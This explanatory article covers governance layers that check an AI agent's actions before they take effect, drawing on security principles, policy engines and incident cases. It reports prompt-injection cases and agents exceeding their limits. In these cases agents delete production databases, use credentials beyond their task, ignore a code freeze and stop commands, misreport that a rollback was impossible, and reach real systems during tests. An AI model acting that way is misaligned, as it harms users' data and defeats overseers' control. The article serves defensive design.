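# The governance layer between an AI agent's decision and its effects: where it can sit, and what is exposed without it

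## How a model's output becomes an action, and what a control point is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action and other software carries it out. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and move money. The model produces only text. Software called a harness sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, parses the reply, runs any action specified in the reply and returns the result to the model for the next round. An effect is a change or disclosure outside the model, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a money transfer.

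A governance layer is software outside the model that examines proposed actions and can stop them before they take effect. Without one, an agent works by direct execution, meaning the harness carries out each proposed action without a separate check first. Developers can end up with direct execution simply by choosing the convenient option. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs tools whenever Claude, the company's model, calls them, and advises developers to write the loop by hand if they need human approval or conditional execution.

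### One refund, four handovers

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness sends this message to the model with a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which each call has an identifier, the tool's name and an input object. For the lamp, the name might be `issue_refund`, and the input might contain the order number, 4417, and the amount, $60.

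No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The request still has to go through four handovers, and a check could be placed at each one.

1. From the model to the harness. The harness parses the reply into a function name and arguments. A check here has the order number, the amount and the whole conversation that led to them.
2. From the harness to the tool. The function may be part of the same program or may run on another machine. In the second case a proxy on the route can inspect the request and refuse to forward it.
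3. From the tool to the payment service. The tool attaches a credential, typically a secret key that belongs to the shop, and sends an ordinary web request. The operating system under the tool can limit which network addresses it reaches.
4. From the payment service's entrance to its records. The service verifies the key, applies its own rules (no refund larger than the original charge, say) and changes the ledger. Only now is there an effect.

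The harness then passes the service's answer to the model as a tool result, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Some of the information behind a request is lost on its way from the model to the service. The payment service receives a valid key and an amount, but usually nothing about the broken lamp.

Many agents call tools on other machines through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. In MCP's architecture, the host application keeps a separate client for each server. The announcement of the July 2026 version gives a figure of nearly half a billion downloads a month for MCP's main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, the method (`tools/call`) and the tool's name travel in the headers of the web request, so a proxy can allow or refuse a tool without opening the body. To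 check the $60, it would normally have to open the body. MCP's draft specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that a human should be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" is a recommendation, so an agent that executes every call without asking for approval can still conform to the protocol.

Some actions take a different route from the refund. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. These tools have usually finished running before the developer's program receives the response, so a check in the shop's harness would come too late to stop them.

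### Why the model's choice is no proof of permission

In conventional shop software, a developer writes the conditions under which the refund function runs. If those conditions require a clerk with the right role to click a button, a refund request is decent evidence that such a clerk clicked it. This inference doesn't hold when an agent issues refunds, because its decision depends on all the text given to the model, including some written by strangers.

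Prompt injection is text the agent reads that steers it into actions its user did not ask for. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The system may follow the line as a command instead of reading it as part of the document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that, for this reason, the problem may never be fully mitigated.

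The agency recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces how this could happen with invoices. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end has correctly authenticated its caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the payment.

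In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave a file-management agent two stored memory records. One was an instruction to preserve files, and the other was a forged order to delete them, with an official-looking header. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025, called the deletion tool in 100% of 150 trials. Without the forged header, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62%. These trials used a single attack wording and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. Across 50 varied wordings and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was 1.21% by the scoring rule fixed in advance and 20.2% if any deletion call counts. Rates this sensitive to wording and scoring are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would fail. More tellingly, the forgery hardly needed to be good, since a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority got the files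 deleted on all ten endpoints tested.

Leong explains that the system prompt, stored memories and tool outputs reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model cannot verify a claim of authority inside a memory record. The software around the model can identify the channel each piece of text came through and can verify a signature. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to authorization and make the authorization decision outside the model.

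### Training, instructions and logs

Developers already have other ways of keeping agents in line, and none of them is a governance layer in the sense used here.

Training is the most effective of them. Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to rank its operator's instructions above text from third parties measurably lowers the rate of unauthorized proposals, and they want it as a first filter. But they object that training doesn't reduce the rate to zero, and an attacker can try again. Suppose an injected message works 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, fifty of them give the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That risk is tolerable for the tone of an email, but not for a payment that nobody can recall. They add that training leaves no record of a policy decision that an auditor could later examine.

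Written instructions in the system prompt have the same defect, since the model they are supposed to restrain is also the one that has to apply them. In another of Leong's experiments, the system prompt granted read-only access and prohibited deletion. Across 7,500 trials on 15 models, the deletion call was still emitted 1.76% of the time, or roughly 130 times. The prohibition probably helped a good deal, but the attack wordings also differed from those in the other experiments, so the figures do not show how much. The deletion tool was still available, and with direct execution each of those calls would have run.

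Logs fail for the simpler reason that they record an action after it has happened. A log can show the shop that its agent refunded the wrong customer, and the shop may get that money back, but it cannot retrieve a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. According to an article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, most companies using AI can record what their systems did but cannot stop an action before it happens. The article cites no survey to support this, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's impression.

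### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what an effective check needs long before there were AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel the US Air Force convened on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Most defences at the time put a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel assumed a malicious user who was already inside, with legitimate access and the ability to run any program. Against such a user, the check has to sit where the machine carries out each program's requests.

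Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which validates every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is allowed for the user behind that program. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that does the validating has to meet three requirements:

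- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the checked program can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the machine suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

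The report then applied this standard to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

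Agent builders have adopted the same three tests. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a monitor that runs as a proxy between the model's client and its MCP tool server. The agent cannot edit ARM's rules because ARM runs in a separate process, and a reviewer can test each of its four layers of deterministic checks separately. The requirement that the monitor always be invoked is harder to meet. ARM meets it on the assumption that the proxy is the only route to the tools, which depends on how ARM is deployed. An agent that also has a command line can use it to act without going through ARM.

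The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Components outside it can misbehave without breaking the protection. For the refund, the base includes the check, its rules and the code that dispatches approved calls. The arrangement is meant to keep the language model out of the base, but the base can also include less obvious parts. Surapani and colleagues count tool schemas, because the harness relies on them to interpret each call. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an authorization monitor with a formally proved core, gives an example in which the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but approves the wrong recipient because the address directory has been compromised.

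### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), published three years after Anderson's report, set out eight design principles that universities still teach. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the page that lists them for a computer security course. Two of the eight principles apply directly to agents.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $50 at noon, a harness that stored an approval for `issue_refund` that morning would still allow a $60 refund.

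Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser, a system refuses any access that no rule allows. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the shop forgets an action when listing what its agent may do, the agent gets a refusal and somebody complains, whereas an action missing from a list of prohibitions goes through and may look entirely normal.

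Neither principle supplies the rules that a monitor enforces. *Agenra* states that its monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy leaves out. In 1,350 sandbox trials, Leong's external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was deleted. Leong presents this as a test that the checks work as designed, not as a measure of resistance to a determined attacker. The same limit appeared in 42 further trials, where an intermediary with a valid permission requested deletions inside the permitted scope, and the files were deleted in 31 of them.

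### Deciding, enforcing, and having no answer

A governance layer does two jobs, which engineers often give to separate components. The decision point evaluates the policy, meaning the operator's rules on which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions. The enforcement point intercepts the action and lets it through, blocks it or holds it. In the shop, the enforcement point might be a few lines in the harness that pause `issue_refund` and send the order number, amount and customer to a decision service, which compares them with the refund rules and returns an answer. The split lets one set of rules serve several enforcement points, but it also lets a company build a decision point without an enforcement point. ISACA's article describes companies that can score risk and detect anomalies, but whose workflows continue regardless because nothing on the live path acts on the score.

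The split also creates a new way to fail, since the decision service can crash, time out or lose its connection. An enforcement point that can't get a decision is fail-closed if it refuses the action and fail-open if it lets the action through. Fail-safe defaults cover a different case, in which the decision point is working but finds no rule that applies. A system can have a strict list of permitted actions and still fail open every time the service that holds the list goes down.

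Failing closed stops every refund during an outage, including the legitimate ones, and support staff will hear about it within minutes. Failing open avoids those complaints, but the unchecked refunds may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about noticeable mistakes therefore favours failing closed, at least for actions that are hard to undo. An operator might reasonably choose to fail open for parcel status lookups. ISACA's article warns about operators who never choose, which leaves the behaviour during an outage to whatever the code happens to do when a request times out.

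## What is left unprotected when actions execute directly

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for the hosting company, Railway, the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

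### PocketOS, step by step

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk where a hosted service keeps its data. A check at this point would have had to compare the deletion with what the task reasonably involved, which is hard for software to determine from a sentence or two of English. A blunter rule, which holds every deletion of storage until a person approves it, only has to recognize the type of action.

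To delete the volume, the agent needed a Railway API token, a secret string that Railway's servers use to verify that a request comes from a customer. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and says he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The token gave access to the whole Railway account. Checking the agent's file access would have required knowing which files the staging job needed, and checking its use of the token would have required knowing the token's purpose, which only PocketOS knew.

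The agent then sent Railway a single web request from the command line to delete the volume. Railway's server confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume. The missing check would have needed a way to tell that the volume belonged to production, the live system. Railway had that information, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a check on the developer's own machine would have had to look up the string first.

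Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it and emailed a link to undo the deletion, but its API had no such delay. A delay is the least demanding check in the sequence, because it requires knowing only that an operation is irreversible. Railway's staff already knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, a customer had reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer did not mention an AI agent.

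The deletion also erased PocketOS's backups, because they were stored on the volume they backed up. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A check could have tested whether any copy would survive the deletion, but this would have required knowing where the copies were. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

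More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters such as the failure of a data centre, and it has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions.

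### What the accounts establish

Several reports get the date wrong. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and described 23 April as the day before the incident. Both details point to Friday 24 April, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Leib's article treats Saturday as the day of the deletion, and the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April.

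Accounts also differ on how much data was lost, probably because Crane's post came out before the recovery. The OECD's entry, which has an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reported as late as August that the backups could not be recovered. But Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. The remaining harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, which is still serious for a small company.

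The two sides agree that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent one authenticated request, and that Railway's API immediately deleted a production volume. They disagree about whether Railway offered a safer token. The evidence for the agent's reasons is much weaker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the public account neither reconstructed nor audited the instructions that reached the agent. Abdelwahab describes the deletion as the agent's own idea, but had no independent view of those instructions.

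Most of what people repeat about the agent's reasons comes from its "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", but a language model asked to explain a disaster produces text that fits the conversation so far, and a contrite list of broken rules fits an angry question. A session log can be used to check which commands the agent ran, but not what it believed beforehand. Even the admission of guilt is doubtful, because the system rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

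In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (2026), Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, who make a database tool, gave small open-weight models ordinary jobs on a simulated shop's databases, with a hazard hidden in most of them. They measured damage by comparing the data before and after each job instead of relying on the agents' reports. Of 739 trials that caused damage, at least 149 ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 26 of the 616 reports agents wrote missed or denied the change. Most reports therefore probably weren't false, at least for these models, but an operator can't tell whether a given report is accurate without inspecting the data.

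### Replit, OpenClaw and a test connected to the internet

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, but the agent deleted the production database, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Lemkin described the application as a demo, though with real data in it, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

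To enforce a freeze, a check in front of the database would have needed to know only whether a freeze was on and whether a command changed anything. But Lemkin's freeze was just an instruction to the model. According to heise online, Replit also used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. Outside a freeze, a check would therefore have struggled to allow a harmless test deletion and refuse the same command on live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the development and production databases that weekend, in a post quoted by The Stack.

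The OpenClaw case involved an email inbox rather than a production system. OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on a home computer and message from their phones. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. It bulk-deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, describes screenshots in which she asks what is going on at 6:00 pm, writes "Do not do that" a minute later, and writes "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

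Yue's explanation was that her instruction to wait was lost in compaction, the process by which a harness shortens older parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read at once. The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, where the conversation presumably never grew long enough to be compacted. A hold on deletions kept outside the model would have survived compaction, because it wouldn't have been part of the conversation. It would have needed to check only whether Yue had approved each deletion. She later called the episode a rookie mistake, Tom's Hardware reports, and commenters told her that OpenClaw does recognize a plain "stop" as a command.

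Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The count of four comes from Anthropic's disclosures about its own models between 30 July and 9 September, excludes a separate case reported by UK government testers, and does not measure how often such incidents occur.

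Crane, Lemkin and Yue each lacked a check between the agent and something valuable. Anthropic's testers believed nothing valuable was within reach, and the models' instructions stated this as fact. A check on outgoing connections could have compared each destination with a list of the test machines and blocked any that weren't on it, without having to judge whether the environment was real. The check would have had to be independent of the setting that had gone wrong.

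### What direct execution removes

An operator who lets actions execute directly gives up four protections.

- The chance to refuse. Abdelwahab describes the contract of Railway's API as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", a mutation being a request that changes something. Railway established that the caller had a valid token, and no component on either side considered whether the volume ought to go. A refusal has to hold on every route, though. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to remove a table that its account was not allowed to remove. In 127 of 288 trials it tried again under administrator names that it had guessed. The databases refused every attempt.

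- A limit narrower than the credential's. Without a separate check, an agent can do whatever any credential within its reach can do, which security engineers call ambient authority. PocketOS's agent had a small job in staging and ended up with power over an entire Railway account. Kaya and colleagues reproduced something close to this by leaving an administrator's password in an application table. The password appeared in front of agents in 106 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, and they used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent used it to make a change that the task had asked for and its own account could not make. Such an agent is doing its assigned job with somebody else's key, and a log of completed tasks would look fine.

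- Time to intervene before an irreversible effect. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a mistake, let alone find the right button. Yue did notice, and had several minutes, but her messages went to the model, which was free to carry on. Railway's dashboard shows how cheap the remedy can be for deletions, because a scheduled deletion costs only some storage for two days. Sent messages and payments are harder, since someone has to hold them before they leave.

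- A record of why the action was allowed. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, distinguish between reconstructing an event and reconstructing the state of the AI system at the time, including the instructions in force, the credentials available, and the controls and approvals that came into play. Their interest is insurance, where a company may have to prove all of this to recover a loss. At PocketOS, Railway could show that a valid token had requested a deletion. Nobody could show which rule permitted an agent on a staging job to delete production storage, because nobody had written or applied one.

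A governance layer would fill only some of the gaps in the record. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the Replit deletion from a public incident entry as four fragments: the user's prompt, the model's output, the tool call and the deletion. It marks the model's reasoning as opaque because the entry does not include it. An external check would not reveal that reasoning either, but it could record the rule it applied, the facts available to it and its decision. These are usually what an auditor needs to determine whether the operator or the software was at fault.

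### Would access control and backups have been enough?

An experienced system administrator might find little new here. On this reading, PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, kept its backups on the disk they were supposed to protect, and relied on a provider whose API deleted things instantly. A careless employee or a faulty script could have done the same damage, as shown by the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. Abdelwahab also proposes ordinary remedies, which are to limit tokens to what the task requires and to provide a way to undo destructive actions.

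Past recoveries support this view. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the teaching site DataTalks.Club, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code manage a migration. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and the agent destroyed the site's live environment, including years of course data. The automated snapshots were lost with the database. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Kaya and colleagues observe that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data.

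In the same experiment, Kaya and colleagues tested backups directly by running a library of scripted mistakes against four common databases, with no model involved. Without preparation, 17 of 21 applicable mistakes on PostgreSQL and 18 of 21 on MySQL caused permanent loss of protected records. With the vendor's minimum recommended backup, no mistake caused such loss on any of the four databases. The researchers read this only as confirmation that the vendors' recipes work, because they took the backup immediately before the mistake, so there was no legitimate work in between that a restore could lose.

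The ordinary remedies could have protected PocketOS, but they may not all have been available. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the episode. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* supports Abdelwahab's claim that narrower tokens existed. It lists tokens limited by workspace, project and environment, but none limited by type of operation. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But if Crane's domains belonged to production services, as custom domains usually do, he needed a production token, and even the narrowest one listed could apparently delete production volumes.

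PocketOS recovered its data from a backup it could hardly have counted on. Eleven days earlier, Railway's staff had told a customer in the same position that the loss was permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, who had deleted the tables inside a database but left the volume intact, asked for the same recovery and was told that this was a very different scenario. Of the ordinary measures, only the narrower token and the delayed deletion would have prevented the rental firms' disruption on Saturday morning, which no backup could undo.

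The objection is right about PocketOS, which needed a check at Railway's end that refused or delayed the deletion, not a product built for AI agents. But that check is itself an enforcement point, at the last handover between the model and its effects, so the disagreement is mostly about where the check should sit and how much information it should have.

The amount of information available to the governance layer matters most when the agent's permissions are already reasonable. Kaya and colleagues ran live agents with full access, then with the restricted accounts that database vendors recommend. On Valkey, a data store where most of the damage came from commands that wipe everything at once, the restricted account blocked those commands, and the number of trials that lost original records fell from 48 of 432 to none. On PostgreSQL, 21 of 432 trials lost original records with either account.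 The restricted PostgreSQL account could still delete rows, which applications normally need to do, and about half of those losses came from agents that followed an instruction hidden in a customer support note. In 6 of 36 trials of a task about freeing disk space, the restricted account blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, and the agent deleted rows from the same table instead. The models were small and ran on one laptop, and the count of original records was added after the first results, so the exact rates matter less than the reason for the difference.

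A crude governance layer didn't stop every mistake either. Kaya and colleagues placed a list of forbidden command patterns in front of the databases and ran the scripted mistakes through it. The stronger version of the list stopped every mass update, while the restricted accounts stopped none, but the same people had written the patterns and the mistakes in the same week. One scripted mistake, much like the error at PocketOS, was a cleanup meant for staging that ran against production. It got past the restricted accounts, the pattern list and the two combined on every database where they tried it, because the command was ordinary and the account was entitled to run it. To refuse it, a check would have needed information that the job was meant for staging and that the target was production.

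## How the layer decides on a single action

A governance layer handles a proposed action in seven steps. It intercepts the action, rewrites it in a standard form, adds facts about the requester and about what has already happened, evaluates the policy, returns a decision, binds the decision to that exact action and records it. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system that works through this sequence and treats the decision as a mathematical function:

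d = f(A, P, S)

Here A is the action in its standard form, P is the policy, S is the state of the system at that moment, and d is the decision, which can be permit, deny or defer. Deferring means holding the action until something changes, such as a person approving it. The function has to be deterministic, meaning the same three inputs always give the same decision. An auditor can then run last month's refunds through this month's policy and see which ones it would deny, without running the agent again.

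Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs, sells this kind of layer, which is a reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that such a boundary is "not optional". The formula is still useful because many wrong decisions come from an error in A, a gap in P or stale information in S.

### Putting the action in a standard form

Models can produce many different tool calls for the same action. One call might be named `deploy` with the environment `prod`, and another `release` with the environment `production`. A rule written only for `deploy` would miss the second call. Faramesh converts both into the same record, with fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the possible extent of the damage and the context. It discards the model's explanation for the call and computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.

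Merging two requests is safe only if the differences between them don't affect the outcome. Fatmi gives an example of three versions of an email that all receive the same hash, although one has an extra space at the end of the body and an extra field with the value null. The space is harmless in an email, but it could matter in a password or a file name. The null is riskier because, in some web interfaces, sending null erases a field, whereas omitting the field keeps its old value. Each tool therefore needs its own conversion rules, written by someone who knows what the tool does with its input. It also helps if the layer executes the standard form instead of the original request, because then the action that runs is at least the one the policy allowed.

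Two identical requests can also both be intended. Faramesh uses the hash to suppress duplicates, which protects the shop when a connection drops and the harness sends the same refund again. But suppose a customer orders two identical lamps and both arrive broken. The agent correctly issues two refunds with the same order number and amount, and the system drops the second as a repeat. Fatmi lets a policy mark certain actions as repeatable, but those actions then lose their protection against accidental retries. A better solution is an identifier that the harness creates once for each intended refund and reuses only when it retries.

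*Agenra* errs in the other direction by limiting each approval to the particular stored values in the approved call. If the agent produces the same summary again, word for word, the new copy needs a new approval. This takes some of the reviewer's time, but an approval never covers something the reviewer didn't see.

### Adding identity and state, then applying the rules

A tool call rarely contains everything the policy depends on. The layer has to add the role and identity behind the request, which must come from a source the agent can't edit. It also has to look up the current state of whatever the action would change. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small checks that read the proposed call and the current database before allowing a write. With an inexpensive model, 78% of the failures were changes that broke the rules without an error message, such as cancelling a booking against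 company policy. The checks helped when a tool would run any well-formed call, but added little when the tool already enforced its own conditions.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a working governance layer that Shaw built. Oathpost sorts the rules in its policy into six groups.

| Group | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is calling, and how they logged in | The caller's credential has not expired |
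| Authorization | Which tools the role may use | An analyst may search company filings and fetch documents, and nothing else |
| Arguments | The values in the call | A search may return at most 100 results |
| Target | Where the call goes | The destination is on a list of approved hosts |
| Quota | How often the caller acts | At most three calls a minute |
| Authority | On whose behalf the caller acts | A delegated call must name the grant that authorizes it |

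Oathpost evaluates every rule and reports pass, fail or not applicable for each, so an operator can see all the reasons for a refusal at once. It can also return changes to the arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out.

Each role in Oathpost runs in one of two modes. In enforce mode, an action proceeds only if the system allows it. In observe mode, the system makes and records the same decision, but the action proceeds regardless. This lets an operator find out which legitimate work a new policy would block, but the policy blocks nothing until someone switches the role to enforce mode.

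A separate setting determines what happens when Oathpost can't produce a decision. By default, the action goes ahead and raises an alert, so an operator who turns on enforce mode without changing this setting has a system that fails open. As a sensible precaution against bugs, Oathpost evaluates each request with two independently written engines and returns an error if they disagree about which rules fail. An error doesn't count as a decision, so a role with the default setting would presumably let the disputed action through.

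### Binding the decision to the action and recording it

A permit for a €60 refund is dangerous if the agent can use it for a €600 one. Faramesh therefore issues each decision as a signed document containing the action's hash, and the executor, the component that performs the action, must reject any request without a matching document. The document can expire and can be limited to one use. It also identifies the policy version and the state behind the decision, so a permit issued under an earlier policy no longer works. This matters for actions that wait in a queue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that was properly approved but should no longer go out because the recipient's details have changed or someone has withdrawn the approval.

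In the last step, Faramesh records the policy version, the decision, the time, and hashes of the action, the state and the previous record. Because each record depends on the one before it, altering a record later breaks the chain, which an auditor can detect. The record proves what the layer decided but not that the payment service paid, so the shop still needs the payment service's own log.

Fatmi measured all this on a single Apple M1 workstation with 256 policies. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds, excluding any network delay between the agent and the layer. The fastest of Oathpost's four configurations had a median of 39.5 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop. Both medians are small compared with the time a large model usually takes to write a reply.

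The security tests are less informative than the timings because the executor was written to require a signed document. Fatmi tried 10,000 direct calls without a document and 10,000 with a document issued for another action, and none succeeded. A million duplicate requests across 64 parallel workers produced no double execution. But a payment service that accepts any request with a valid key would not check for the document, so the guarantee would not hold. The reported coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation is also hard to reconcile with the other results, since Fatmi defines coverage so that it falls below 1 only when an action runs without a valid document. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program, but this does not explain how any of them could have run.

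### Refunds with a daily limit

Suppose a shop allows its agent to make refunds of up to €100 each and €500 a day in total. By noon the agent has made five €90 refunds, totaling €450, and another customer is owed €90. The new refund is under the €100 limit, but it would bring the day's total to €540, so the layer must refuse it. The policy is the same as before, and the request differs from the first five only in the customer and order number, but the state, here the total already refunded that day, has changed. A layer that checked each call in isolation would keep approving €90 refunds past the daily limit.

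Keeping a running total isn't enough if the shop handles several customers at once. Suppose the agent has made four refunds totaling €360, and two more requests for €90 arrive at the same moment, when there is room for only one. The first check reads €360, calculates €450 and permits the refund. Before it updates the total, the second check also reads €360 and does the same. The shop pays both customers, bringing the day's total to €540. Both decisions were correct for the total they used, so testing the rules one request at a time would never reveal the problem.

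*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this failure with spending on model usage. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each checked it before making a call that turned out to cost 23. All three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, so the total was 69. This happened in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it occurs in practice. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 public reports about agent software.

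The remedy is to check the total and set the money aside in one indivisible step. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this works, using a condition that must hold at all times:

reserved + committed ≤ B

B is the budget, committed is the amount already spent, and reserved is the amount set aside for approved actions that haven't finished. The first of the two refunds reserves €90, which brings the sum to €450. The second would bring it to €540, so the layer refuses it, even though the first hasn't been paid out yet. The proof covers retries, delegation to other agents and any order of events, but only for a single budget. If every conversation with a customer had its own €500 allowance, two conversations could pay out €1,000, so the daily limit has to be tracked in one ledger that all conversations share.

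In Khan's experiment, a lock combined with a reservation prevented overspending in all 30 trials, but it also rejected a call that would have fitted within the limit. Two calls would have cost 46 units together, but the system had to reserve an estimated 31 for each, and the total of 62 was over the limit. Refunds don't have this problem because the amount is known in advance.

Faramesh appears to be open to the simultaneous-refund error. Its policies can include spending ceilings, but according to the implementation notes, the system updates its accounts only after granting a permit. Its duplicate protection doesn't help, because refunds to two different customers have different hashes. The million-request test used only identical requests, so it didn't cover this case. The notes aren't binding, so a developer could add reservations.

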